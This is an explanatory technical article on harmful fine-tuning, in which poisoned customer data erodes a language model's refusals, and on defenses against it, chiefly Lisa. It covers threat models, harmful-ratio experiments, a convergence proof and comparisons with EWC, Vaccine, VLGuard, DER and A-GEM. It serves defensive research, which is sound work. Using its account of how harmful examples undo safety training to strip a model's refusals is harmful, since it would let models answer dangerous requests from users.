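# Lisa and other defenses that act while a language model is fine-tuned on harmful user data

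## Harmful fine-tuning and how Lisa changes the training run

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that contains harmful examples, which causes a language model to lose its safety training. Developers train a language model on a large body of text and then train it to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a theft. Fine-tuning is any later round of training on a smaller dataset, usually to fit the model to one customer's task. It alters the same weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) that produce the refusals, and a small share of harmful examples in the customer's data can be enough to undo the refusals. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) class harmful fine-tuning, data poisoning and jailbreaks as attacks that run from data to model. Unlike a jailbreak, which works through a specially written prompt, harmful fine-tuning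 leaves a model that complies with plainly worded dangerous requests.

Lisa, short for "Lazy(i) safety alignment", is a defense for companies that fine-tune models for their customers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Lisa* that the company alternate between training on safety data and training on the customer's data, and penalize moving the weights far from where they were at the last switch. Related methods penalize drift from the original model, mix stored safety examples into the customer's data (replay), or edit the gradients, which are the directions in which training moves the weights.

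### The service and the threat model

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical service. A customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts, each with the answer the model should give, then chooses a base model and starts a job. OpenAI runs the training, hosts the new model and returns an identifier that the customer uses to send it prompts. The customer never holds the weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the ordinary form of this training, adjusts the weights at each step to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answers more probable. Researchers use SFT without any defense as the baseline for measuring defenses.

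OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned stay available until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft's Foundry platform also offered fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Microsoft (2026) published a walkthrough for it in February.

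This division of labor determines what the attacker and defender can each do. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by the same Georgia Tech group (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the user controls only the data. The provider controls the training algorithm, its settings and the deployment, and holds an alignment dataset of harmful prompts paired with safe answers. A fraction *p* of the user's examples, called the harmful ratio, pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers, and the remaining 1 − *p* are ordinary examples of the user's task. The user may not intend any harm, and the survey treats carelessly collected data as the more common case. In the deliberate attack it describes, a user corrupts a model to make the provider legally liable for its answers. Several groups have found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when all the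 data is harmless (*p* = 0).

Providers try to remove harmful examples before training. On its Azure service, Microsoft screens the training data, fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, and tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. But when Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model for their survey, it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. At those rates, a filter applied to 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful, would miss about 39 harmful examples and discard about 164 harmless ones. The Lisa threat model therefore assumes that the provider cannot easily separate harmful from harmless data and has to train on the mixture. Repeating the full safety training after every customer's job is also unattractive because it is expensive and may reduce the performance the customer paid for.

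Lisa and similar defenses work only if the provider runs the training. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them with plain SFT and skip the defense, so these methods don't protect openly released models.

Some defenses harden the model before any user data arrives. *Antibody* (2026) notes that the provider only has to do this once for all later fine-tuning. Other defenses, including Lisa, act during the user's training run. According to *Surgery* (2026), they usually limit how far the model moves from the aligned model (the model after safety training and before the user's data) and filter out harmful examples. The rest repair the model after fine-tuning, without what *SafeTuneBed* (2025) calls "full retraining".

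### Two scores, and why one of them hides the attack

The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe. Fine-tuning accuracy (FA) is the fine-tuned model's score on the user's own task. A defense has to keep HS low without reducing FA much, since a customer has no use for a model that refuses everything or hasn't learned the task.

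The Lisa experiments measure HS using 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers, and the moderation model that accompanies it. The main user task is SST-2, in which the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and FA is the share of 872 test sentences it labels correctly. Other groups ask GPT-4 to grade harmfulness on a five-point scale or search the answers for set phrases, so HS values from different papers are rarely directly comparable. The safety examples and the harmful examples in the Lisa experiments also both came from BeaverTails, so the provider's safety data resembles the attack more closely than a real provider could count on.

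Huang and colleagues begin the Lisa paper by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B without a defense. They took the version without Meta's safety training, aligned it by SFT on BeaverTails prompts with safe answers, and then fine-tuned it on SST-2 with varying shares of harmful data mixed in. They report that with 5% harmful examples, HS rose by over 15 points whether or not they had aligned the model first, though their later results table shows a slightly smaller rise for the aligned model, from 34.6 to 49.1. FA was 95.3% with or without the harmful examples, so a provider who checks only how well the model does the customer's task would not notice the change.

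The moderation model flagged about 34% of the aligned model's answers before any user data arrived, and this is the baseline for every later score. The model is therefore weakly aligned, and most of the defenses' scores on it fall between 34 and the low fifties. A low HS doesn't prove that safety training was good. The unaligned model scored 24.1 after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, lower than the aligned one, probably because a model trained to reply "positive" or "negative" answers some harmful prompts with too little content to be flagged.

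As *p* rose, the aligned model's loss on the alignment dataset (roughly, how low a probability it assigns to the safe answers) also rose, which Huang and colleagues interpret as forgetting. In the survey's experiments, training on harmful data also lowered the loss on other harmful answers that the model had never seen, so what it learns from a few bad examples generalizes. A defense can therefore try to preserve the safe behavior or to suppress the harmful knowledge. Lisa tries to preserve the safe behavior, so it needs only the alignment dataset and no harmful answers.

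### Alternating between two datasets

The starting point for Lisa is a joint objective for the user's training run:

$$\min_{w}\; f(w) + h(w)$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights, $f(w)$ is the next-token loss on the alignment dataset, and $h(w)$ is the same loss on the user's dataset. Minimizing the sum should give a model that learns the user's task and still answers harmful prompts safely.

The two halves of this formula conflict because $h$ includes the harmful examples. A perfect minimizer would reproduce the harmful answers in the user's file but refuse every other harmful request. The survey lists that outcome among the ideals for the field and reports no known method that achieves it. In practice, minimizing the sum is a compromise, and the defender has to choose how much of the training goes to each half.

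The simplest way to pursue the joint objective is replay, in which the provider mixes safety examples into the user's data and trains on the mixture. Huang and colleagues object that the amount of safety data then has to grow with the amount of user data, so every job takes more compute. Their alternative, bi-state optimization (BSO), keeps the datasets separate. The model trains for $K_1$ steps on the alignment dataset, then for $K_2$ steps on the user's data, and repeats this cycle $T$ times. The provider sets the share of training spent on safety by choosing $K_1$ and $K_2$.

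That share turns out to matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues fixed the harmful ratio at *p* = 0.1 and varied the split within each cycle of 1,000 steps:

| Safety steps per cycle | User steps per cycle | HS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 34.0 |
| 900 | 100 | 37.3 |
| 700 | 300 | 42.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 46.0 |
| 300 | 700 | 46.4 |
| 100 | 900 | 48.4 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 51.6 |

With no safety steps, BSO is the same as SFT and has an HS of 51.6. With no user steps, HS stays at the aligned model's starting value, but the model isn't trained on the user's task. An even split lowers HS to 46.0, about a third of the way from SFT's score to the aligned model's, but uses half of all steps on data the customer did not send. A provider who wants to keep the overhead down would prefer something like 100 safety steps to 900 user steps, which lowers HS by only 3.2 points compared with SFT.

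Small differences in this table mean little. A score near 50 from 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 46.0 and 46.4 are indistinguishable. Elsewhere, the paper reports an HS of 49.0 instead of 48.4 for the same 100/900 setting. However, harmful answers increase as the number of safety steps falls, and this trend is too sustained and regular to be noise.

### Excess drift

One possible explanation is that 100 steps are too few to restore what the model loses over 900. Huang and colleagues looked for a more specific explanation by tracking three quantities during training for several splits.

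They tracked the loss on the alignment dataset, which rose sharply when safety steps were few. They also tracked the size of the combined gradient, $\|\nabla f(w_t) + \nabla h(w_t)\|$, which falls to zero when no small change in the weights would reduce the sum of the two losses. It came close to zero with a 900/100 split and was less stable with the other splits. Finally, they measured drift. The weights at each switch from one dataset to the other form a switching checkpoint, and drift is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between consecutive switching checkpoints, summed over the model. The 900/100 split had the smallest drift and the lowest alignment loss.

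From this they conjectured that excess drift causes the trouble. During a long block on one dataset, the weights move toward values that suit only that dataset, and the short block that follows cannot bring them back. The order of the blocks makes this worse for safety because each cycle ends on the user's data. If a run stops after a full cycle, the model's last 900 training steps were on data that may be poisoned.

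The measurements are consistent with this account but don't establish it. Giving more steps to safety data reduces drift, but it also gives the model more practice at refusing, and comparing splits can't show which of the two lowered HS. The paper rightly says only that drift "could be" the culprit. Lisa allows a better test because it reduces drift by other means while keeping the split fixed.

### The two updates

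Lisa keeps the alternation of BSO and adds a proximal term to each block, a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and the last switching checkpoint. Cycle $t$ begins with weights $u_t$. The safety block comes first:

$$s_t = \arg\min_{w}\; \Big[\, f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - u_t\|^2 \,\Big]$$

The user block follows:

$$u_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\; \Big[\, h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - s_t\|^2 \,\Big]$$

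As before, $f$ is the loss on the alignment dataset and $h$ the loss on the user's data. $\arg\min_w$ means "the weights that make the following expression smallest". The checkpoint from the last user block is $u_t$ (in the first cycle, this is the aligned model), and the checkpoint from the safety block that just finished is $s_t$. The double bars denote Euclidean length, so $\|w - u_t\|^2$ is the sum of the squared changes in all the trained weights since the switch. The number $\rho$ (rho) sets the strength of the penalty. The provider takes only $K_1$ steps on the first expression and $K_2$ on the second, so neither minimization runs to completion.

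At the start of a block the weights sit on the checkpoint and the penalty is zero. As they move away, it pulls them back with a force proportional to the distance. If the safety block did run to completion, the pull of the loss and the pull of the penalty would cancel, and the weights would have moved by

$$s_t - u_t = -\frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla f(s_t)$$

The same relation holds for the user block, with $h$ in place of $f$. A larger $\rho$ therefore means the weights move less in each block for a given gradient, which is the "laziness" in the method's name. With $\rho = 0$, the penalty vanishes and Lisa reduces to BSO. As $\rho$ approaches infinity, the weights' movement shrinks to zero, and the customer receives the original aligned model, which is safe but untrained for the task. Huang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem that requires $\rho$ to exceed a threshold set by the smoothness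 of the losses.

These formulas don't identify harmful examples, so the penalty slows learning from the user's good and bad data in the same way. Lisa can only help if the model learns the user's task well with a smaller change to its weights than it takes to lose its refusals, and whether it does depends on the task.

By default, Huang and colleagues use 100 safety steps and 900 user steps per cycle, with $\rho = 1$. They train with LoRA, which fits small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The rank, which sets the size of those matrices, is 8. They do the safety training with one set of LoRA matrices and merge it into the model before the user's run begins. Lisa then trains only a second set, so the distance in the penalty covers those matrices and not all seven billion parameters. The standard attack is a file of 5,000 examples with *p* = 0.1. An SST-2 run makes 20 passes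 over the data at five examples per step, for a total of 20,000 steps, or about 20 cycles. Lisa and the baselines all use a low learning rate of 0.00001.

The proximal term predates Lisa. Huang and colleagues trace it in part to federated learning, in which many devices each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the copies. Each copy tends to drift toward its own device's data, and since 2018 researchers have used the same squared distance to keep it near the shared model. In Lisa, two datasets take the place of the many devices, and a single model trains on them in turn, so there is no server averaging the results.

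A more familiar safeguard would tie the whole run to the aligned model. Huang and colleagues include such a method among their baselines, EWC (elastic weight consolidation), which was first devised to stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. As they describe it, EWC adds $\|w - w_{\text{align}}\|^2$ to the user's loss, where $w_{\text{align}}$ is the aligned model's weights. This anchor never moves, so the model is penalized for any distance from it until the end of the run. Lisa's anchor moves at every switch and the penalty starts again from zero, so the weights can travel far over 20 cycles as long as no single block takes them far. That freedom shows in FA, which at *p* = 0.1 on SST-2 was 94.8% with Lisa and 11.6% with EWC. However, the proximal term puts no fixed limit on how far the final model may end up from the aligned one, so over a long run Lisa relies on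 the recurring safety blocks to preserve refusals.

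## The convergence proof and the authors' own experiments

Huang and colleagues support Lisa with a convergence theorem and experiments on three open models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. The theorem describes where the weights settle if training alternates indefinitely between safety blocks and user blocks. It covers only the losses on the alignment dataset and the user data, so it is relevant to safety only as far as a low alignment loss means fewer harmful answers.

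### What the theorem guarantees

The proof assumes that both losses are smooth: if the weights move by some distance, the gradient of each loss changes by at most a constant $L$ times that distance. The proximal strength $\rho$ must be greater than $L$. Some subsequence of the checkpoints must also converge, which happens whenever the weights stay within a bounded region. The remaining assumption, the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition, concerns the shape of a combined function, the potential:

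$$D(s,u) = f(s) + h(u) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|s-u\|^2$$

$D$ is the safety loss at the safety checkpoint $s$, plus the user loss at the user checkpoint $u$, plus the penalty for the distance between them. Each block of Lisa minimizes $D$ over one checkpoint while the other stays fixed, so $D$ never rises. When $\rho > L$, each cycle lowers $D$ by at least $(\rho - L)/2$ times the sum of the squared distances that the two checkpoints moved. Since the losses have a lower bound, $D$ cannot keep falling by a fixed amount, so the movement per cycle must shrink to zero.

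At the end of a block, the gradient of the loss balances the pull of the penalty. Adding the balance equations for the two blocks gives

$$\nabla f(s_t) + \nabla h(u_{t+1}) = -\rho\,(u_{t+1} - u_t)$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as the movement does, so in the limit $\nabla f(s^*) + \nabla h(u^*) = 0$. The KL condition determines how fast this happens. It requires the size of the gradient of $D$ near the limit to be at least proportional to $(D - D^*)^\theta$, where $D^*$ is the limiting value and $\theta$ is at least 0 and less than 1. This rules out extremely flat regions where progress could stall. If $\theta = 0$, Lisa reaches the limit after finitely many cycles. For positive $\theta$ up to ½, the error bound shrinks by a constant factor per cycle, and for $\theta$ above ½ it shrinks more slowly.

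Huang and colleagues call such a limit a stationary point of the joint problem, meaning a point where no small change in the weights would reduce $f + h$. This claim would follow if $s^*$ and $u^*$ were the same weights, but the proof doesn't show that they are.

### A model with one weight

A toy case shows how far apart they can be. Let $f(w) = w^2/2$ and $h(w) = (w-1)^2/2$, so that the safety data pull the single weight toward 0 and the user's data pull it toward 1. The joint loss is lowest at 0.5. Lisa starts from an aligned model at $w = 0$ and solves every block exactly:

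| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User checkpoint after cycle 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| User checkpoint after cycle 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.166 |
| User checkpoint after cycle 3 | 1 | 0.656 | 0.228 |
| Limit of the user checkpoints | 1 | 0.667 | 0.524 |
| Limit of the safety checkpoints | 0 | 0.333 | 0.476 |

With $\rho = 1$, the gradients at the two limits are 1/3 and −1/3, and they cancel as the theorem requires. But the customer receives the user checkpoint, at 2/3, where the joint loss still has a slope of 1/3. The delivered model is biased toward the user's data because each cycle ends on it. With no penalty, the condition holds trivially because each checkpoint sits at the minimum of its own loss, where the gradient is zero. The safety data then has no effect on the delivered model. So meeting the theorem's condition doesn't guarantee that the delivered model is good at both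 tasks.

A larger $\rho$ brings the checkpoints closer together but slows convergence. The joint slope at the delivered model is at most $L/\rho$ times the slope of the user's loss there, and with $\rho = 10$ the limit is close to the optimum. However, each cycle closes only 17% of the remaining distance when $\rho = 10$, compared with 75% when $\rho = 1$. The slower version reaches 0.512 after 20 cycles, about the length of the standard SST-2 run, but after two cycles it has barely begun to learn the user's task.

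The smoothness constant is 1 in this example, so the convergence-rate theorem excludes the boundary case $\rho = 1$. The weights still converge, as they do here for any positive $\rho$. Huang and colleagues say that a large enough $\rho$ is necessary to guarantee convergence, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient.

Optimization researchers had found the same gap in related methods. *Proximal alternating minimization and projection methods for nonconvex problems* (Attouch, Bolte and colleagues, 2008), which the Lisa paper cites, proves that a similar alternating scheme converges to a critical point of the penalized function, here $D$, and not of $f + h$. *FedSplit* (Pathak and Wainwright, 2020) examines FedProx, a federated method that averages penalized updates from many devices. It shows that even on least-squares problems with exact updates, FedProx generally converges to a point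 other than the joint optimum unless all devices' losses share a minimum. For Lisa, that exception would require the same weights to minimize the loss on both the safety data and the poisoned user data. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) gives an example in which FedProx reaches the true solution only if its step size, the counterpart of $1/\rho$, shrinks to zero.

The proof also assumes that each block minimizes its expression exactly, but Lisa takes a fixed number of steps with AdamW, a standard optimizer. Huang and colleagues do not estimate $L$ for their language models, so it is unclear whether their default of $\rho = 1$ meets the condition. Their measurements are more useful here than the theorem. They tracked the joint gradient at a single set of weights and found that it approached zero under Lisa with a large $\rho$, while under BSO it fell at first and then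 rose.

### Results on SST-2

The main experiments fine-tune Llama-2-7B for the SST-2 film-review task on a user's file of 5,000 examples. Lisa and BSO draw on 10,000 safety examples during fine-tuning. VLGuard, a replay method originally designed for models that read images, mixes 1,000 of them into the user's file. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal features during the earlier safety training so that fine-tuning disturbs them less, and then uses plain SFT.

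| Method | HS, clean data | HS, p = 0.05 | HS, p = 0.1 | HS, p = 0.3 | FA, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 95.0 |
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 94.3 |
| EWC | 38.3 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 46.5 | 11.6 |
| VLGuard | 33.8 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 49.3 | 95.2 |
| BSO | 34.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 95.2 |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 43.6 | 94.8 |

At *p* = 0.1, Lisa's HS is 11.4 percentage points below SFT's and 3.7 below VLGuard's, with almost the same FA. Lisa also beats VLGuard at every other harmful ratio tested, though not on clean data. Lisa trains on a wider variety of safety examples than VLGuard does, but that can't explain the difference, since BSO trains on the same variety and does worse than VLGuard.

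These scores should be compared with the aligned model's baseline of about 34. At *p* = 0.1, harmful examples raise SFT's score 17.0 points above its clean score and raise Lisa's by 5.3. Lisa therefore prevents about two-thirds of the increase, but the moderation model still flags two answers in five. At *p* = 0.3, Lisa prevents about half of the increase.

HS also has something like a ceiling. When every example in the file was harmful (*p* = 1), SFT's HS was 52.6, about the same as at *p* = 0.1. Lisa's was 44.1, an advantage of 8.5 of the roughly 20 points between floor and ceiling. FA was low for both, 20.9% for SFT and 13.7% for Lisa, because the file contained nothing about the user's task.

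Huang and colleagues also tried a stealthier attack, which fine-tunes on 100 ordinary-looking examples that other researchers had picked because they tend to break safety training. HS rose by 0.7 points under SFT and not at all under Lisa. The attack did so little damage even without Lisa that the test provides almost no evidence about how well the defense works.

### Which part of Lisa does the work

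To separate the two ingredients, Huang and colleagues ran each without the other and averaged the scores over five files, from clean data to *p* = 0.3:

| Version | Average HS | Average FA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Alternation only (BSO) | 46.12 | 95.18 |
| Proximal term only | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.58 | 94.75 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that both parts are necessary, which is true if the provider wants low HS and high FA together. The proximal term alone lowers HS by 15.8 points compared with SFT, and alternation alone lowers it by 2.2. But adding the safety blocks to the proximal term raises HS by 7.1 points and FA by 7.7. Huang and colleagues attribute the low FA of the proximal term alone to weights that stay near their starting point. Lisa's moving anchor probably raises both scores because it lets the weights move further, so the model learns more from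 the user's file, including the harmful part.

Varying $\rho$ with the split fixed at 100 safety steps to 900 user steps provides the test of the drift conjecture that comparing splits could not:

| ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS | 49.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| FA | 95.4 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 94.5 |

Less drift goes with fewer harmful answers here, even though the amount of safety training stays the same. The conjecture was, more specifically, that drift does harm by undoing the balance between the two datasets. The penalty-only result suggests a simpler explanation, in which the penalty slows the learning of harmful examples whether or not there are safety blocks to balance.

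Staying close to the aligned model also does not guarantee safety. In a stress test reported in *Safety Anchor* (2026), a model trained on harmful examples under a strict distance limit grew much more harmful between steps 60 and 600, while its distance from the aligned model stayed stable. According to the theory in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), when a method keeps the weights near the aligned model, the trade-off between safety and task performance depends on how sensitive the model is to small changes around that point.

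On SST-2 the default $\rho = 1$ looks too low, since $\rho = 10$ lowers HS by another 4.6 points and FA by only 0.6. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) instead uses $\rho = 0.1$, chosen from three candidates to balance task performance against robustness. In the sweep above, that setting is only 1.6 points better than no penalty, so a weak result for Lisa in a later comparison may partly reflect the choice of $\rho$.

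The ablation shows that a fixed anchor alone can't account for EWC's poor results, including its average FA of 18.23%. This version of EWC uses a fixed anchor without the original method's importance weights. According to Huang and colleagues, the penalty-only version of Lisa also stays near the aligned model, yet it reaches 87% FA and a much lower HS than EWC. An excessive penalty might explain EWC's low FA, but a model that barely moved should have kept an HS near 34, and EWC's reached 46.5. These results look more like a sign of a poorly tuned or faulty baseline than evidence against fixed anchors.

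### The cost in accuracy on harder tasks

SST-2 asks for a one-word answer, and a model can learn it with a small change to its weights. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that require several steps of reasoning, is more demanding. Huang and colleagues trained on it for 50 passes instead of 20, again with *p* = 0.1:

| Model | HS, SFT | HS, Lisa | FA, SFT | FA, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
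| OPT-2.7B | 53.8 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.3 | 36.8 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 | 36.7 | 24.3 | 28.0 |

HS comes close to the floor on all three models, which is better than on SST-2. But Llama-2 loses 4.2 points of accuracy, and OPT loses nearly two-thirds of its few correct answers. These losses reflect the slow learning seen in the toy example. Mistral, however, gains 3.7 points. SFT brought Mistral to 34.6% without safety training, so the safety training had apparently damaged its mathematics, and Lisa may have recovered part of the loss. But with 1,000 test questions, the gain is less than twice its standard error.

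The amount of user data matters for the same reason. On SST-2 with 1,000 examples, a run lasts about four cycles, and Lisa reached 91.3% FA, compared with 95.1% for SFT. Its HS was 34.8, almost the same as the aligned model's. With 5,000 examples, Lisa's FA caught up with SFT's and its HS rose to 40.2.

Mistral's results on two other tasks fit the pattern loosely. On AG News, where the task is to identify the topic of a news story, Lisa lowered HS from 52.4 to 40.5 and FA from 91.9% to 89.6%. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and FA there is the share of answers that ChatGPT rates above those of an older OpenAI model. On this task, Lisa lowered HS from 38.5 to 33.1 and FA from 45.6% to 41.4%. AlpacaEval is the closest of the four tasks to what people use chatbots for, but with only 122 test prompts, a 4-point change in FA could easily be chance.

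### Adding Vaccine or a data filter

Because Lisa doesn't change the original safety training, a provider can combine it with a defense that hardens the model beforehand. Aligning with Vaccine and then fine-tuning with Lisa gave an average HS of 32.86 on SST-2, compared with 46.86 for Vaccine alone and 39.58 for Lisa alone. FA was 93.97%. The improvement over Vaccine is 14.0 percentage points, although Huang and colleagues give it as 23% in their text. Most of Vaccine's benefit to Lisa is already present on clean data, where the combination has an HS of 27.9, 7 points below Lisa alone. From clean data to *p* = 0.3, HS rises by 9.7 points for the combination and 8.7 for Lisa alone.

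Filtering the user's file first also helps. Averaged over harmful ratios from 0.1 to 1, HS was 45.92 with SFT, 39.92 with Lisa, 39.08 with a filter followed by SFT, and 34.18 with a filter followed by Lisa. The filter alone did about as well as Lisa alone on HS, and its FA was higher. But the experiment favors the filter, because the BeaverTails moderation model both removed the harmful examples and scored the fine-tuned models. If the moderation model misses some kind of harmful answer in the user's file, it will probably miss the same kind when a fine-tuned model produces it.

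### Overhead, limits and missing error bars

A thousand training steps took 125.11 seconds with Lisa and 115.53 with SFT, an increase of 8.3%. Memory use rose by 3.14 GB to 51.11 GB, and BSO without the penalty accounts for most of that increase. Lisa's thousand steps include both safety steps and user steps, so a provider who wanted to give the customer's data as many steps as SFT does would need a run one-ninth longer, which would bring the extra time to about 20%.

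Huang and colleagues name this overhead as Lisa's main limitation, since it recurs with every customer's job. They also tested Lisa only on models they had aligned by SFT. Commercial developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The experiments don't show whether Lisa preserves that kind of safety training equally well.

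None of the results tables has error bars. On the conference's checklist, Huang and colleagues answered "Yes" to the question about statistical significance and pointed to their repeated experiments in different settings, but these don't measure how much a score varies when the same experiment is rerun. The paper happens to repeat a few experiments, and the results suggest that scores vary a good deal. At *p* = 0.1 on SST-2, SFT scores 51.6 in the main table and 46.2 in the filtering experiment, and Lisa scores 40.2 and 37.3. Lisa's FA on GSM8K with Llama-2 is 17.9% in one table and 14.3% in another, under what appear to be the same settings. Lisa's advantage over SFT is larger than these discrepancies and recurs across models and tasks, so it is probably real for this setup. Its 3.7-point lead over VLGuard at *p* = 0.1 would not mean much without the similar leads at the other harmful ratios.

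*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) reports error bars for newer models, based on three random seeds per defense. It again uses BeaverTails for the safety data, the harmful data and the scoring. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2 and *p* = 0.1, HS was 42.1 ± 2.3 with Lisa and 43.7 ± 3.7 with SFT, against 35.0 for the aligned model. The 1.6-point difference is smaller than either standard deviation. The files had only 1,000 examples and the runs lasted about 2,000 steps, which is two cycles at Lisa's default settings, so Lisa had little time to work. But in the original experiments, with files of the same size and about four cycles, Lisa lowered HS by 9.9 points.

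HS also starts high in the newer tests. Entesari and Fazlyab took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and trained it further for safety on BeaverTails. Its HS rose from 55.3 to 78.6 before they added any harmful data.

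## Comparisons with other defenses on poisoned training data

Later research groups have compared Lisa with newer defenses against the same kind of attack. Lisa outperforms plain SFT in most of these tests. It usually does worse than the group's proposed method, but the margin depends on settings that differ between papers.

### Methods from continual learning

Continual learning studies how to train a network on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety training as the first task and fine-tuning on the customer's data as the second. They aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples from the WildJailbreak collection and took the harmful training examples from BeaverTails, so the safety data resembles the attack less closely than in the Lisa experiments. The test prompts came from three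 other collections, and Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. They report the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, which can be read like HS.

Alssum and colleagues restored the importance weights that EWC lacked in the Lisa paper:

$$\min_w\; h(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{\text{align},i})^2$$

As before, $h$ is the loss on the user's data. The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how sensitive the safety loss is to weight $i$, so weights that matter little for safety can change freely.

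LwF (Learning without Forgetting) penalizes changes in the model's last hidden state, the vector from which it predicts the next token. For each of the customer's examples, the loss includes the squared distance between this vector and the one the aligned model produces. LwF needs no safety data.

A-GEM (Average Gradient Episodic Memory) edits the gradient. It stores some safety examples and computes their gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ alongside the customer's gradient $g_{\text{user}}$. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it replaces the customer's gradient with

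$$g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

This removes the part of the step that would raise the loss on the stored examples, at least for small steps.

DER (Dark Experience Replay) stores safety prompts together with the aligned model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token. During fine-tuning on the user's data, it replays these prompts and penalizes the squared difference between the current and stored logits. Ordinary replay provides only the correct token at each position, while the stored logits also include the aligned model's scores for all the other tokens.

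Each table cell gives ASR and then the task score. For code, the task score is the percentage of programming problems solved. SafeInstr is ordinary replay. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Method | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, p = 0.1 | SST-2, clean | SST-2, p = 0.1 | Code, clean | Code, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.0 / 24.8 | 76.7 / 22.4 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 46.4 / 20.7 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
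| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | – | 1.6 / 92.2 | – | 8.7 / 8.5 | – |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 | 4.3 / 18.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 16.6 / 20.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 0.4 / 20.7 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 2.3 / 20.8 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 0.5 / 18.9 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| SafeInstr | – | 5.8 / 21.4 | – | 6.4 / 94.7 | – | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| Lisa | 0.0 / 19.6 | 1.8 / 20.0 | – | 6.6 / 95.1 | – | 1.2 / 17.1 |

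Harmless mathematics problems alone raised SFT's ASR to 66%. EWC with Fisher weights learned SST-2 almost as well as SFT, whereas the unweighted version in the Lisa paper reached only 11.6%, which strengthens the suspicion that that baseline was faulty. But the model was still unsafe after training on GSM8K with EWC, and EWC lost more than half of the code score. Alssum and colleagues did not test EWC on poisoned data.

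A-GEM worked almost perfectly on clean data and much less well on poisoned data. Its projection can block a step that would raise the loss on stored safety data, but A-GEM never trains the model to lower that loss, so any damage that gets past the projection probably accumulates.

LwF's ASR is identical on clean and poisoned data for all three tasks, which looks like a copying error. On GSM8K, its ASR jumps to 55.6 at *p* = 0.2, so LwF is a poor choice for heavily poisoned files even if the lower figures are right.

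Alssum and colleagues rank DER best overall. At *p* = 0.1, DER and Lisa performed similarly, with Lisa's ASR slightly lower on GSM8K and code. At *p* = 0.3 on GSM8K, DER's ASR was 4.8 and Lisa's was 7.1. The gap was wider on Mistral-7B, where DER's ASR was 7.1 and Lisa's was 19.5, with almost equal accuracy. On Gemma-2B, Lisa had the lower ASR (0.6 against 4.0), but the model trained with it solved only 21.0% of the problems, compared with 32.6% for DER and 30.4% for SFT.

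The stored logits probably explain part of DER's success, since SafeInstr replays safety examples without them and has a higher ASR on all three tasks, though only slightly higher on SST-2. The provider records the logits before the customer's data arrives, so a poisoned file cannot change them. DER also applies its penalty only to safety prompts, whereas LwF applies its penalty to the customer's examples, so on the harmful ones the two parts of LwF's loss push the probability of the same answer in opposite directions.

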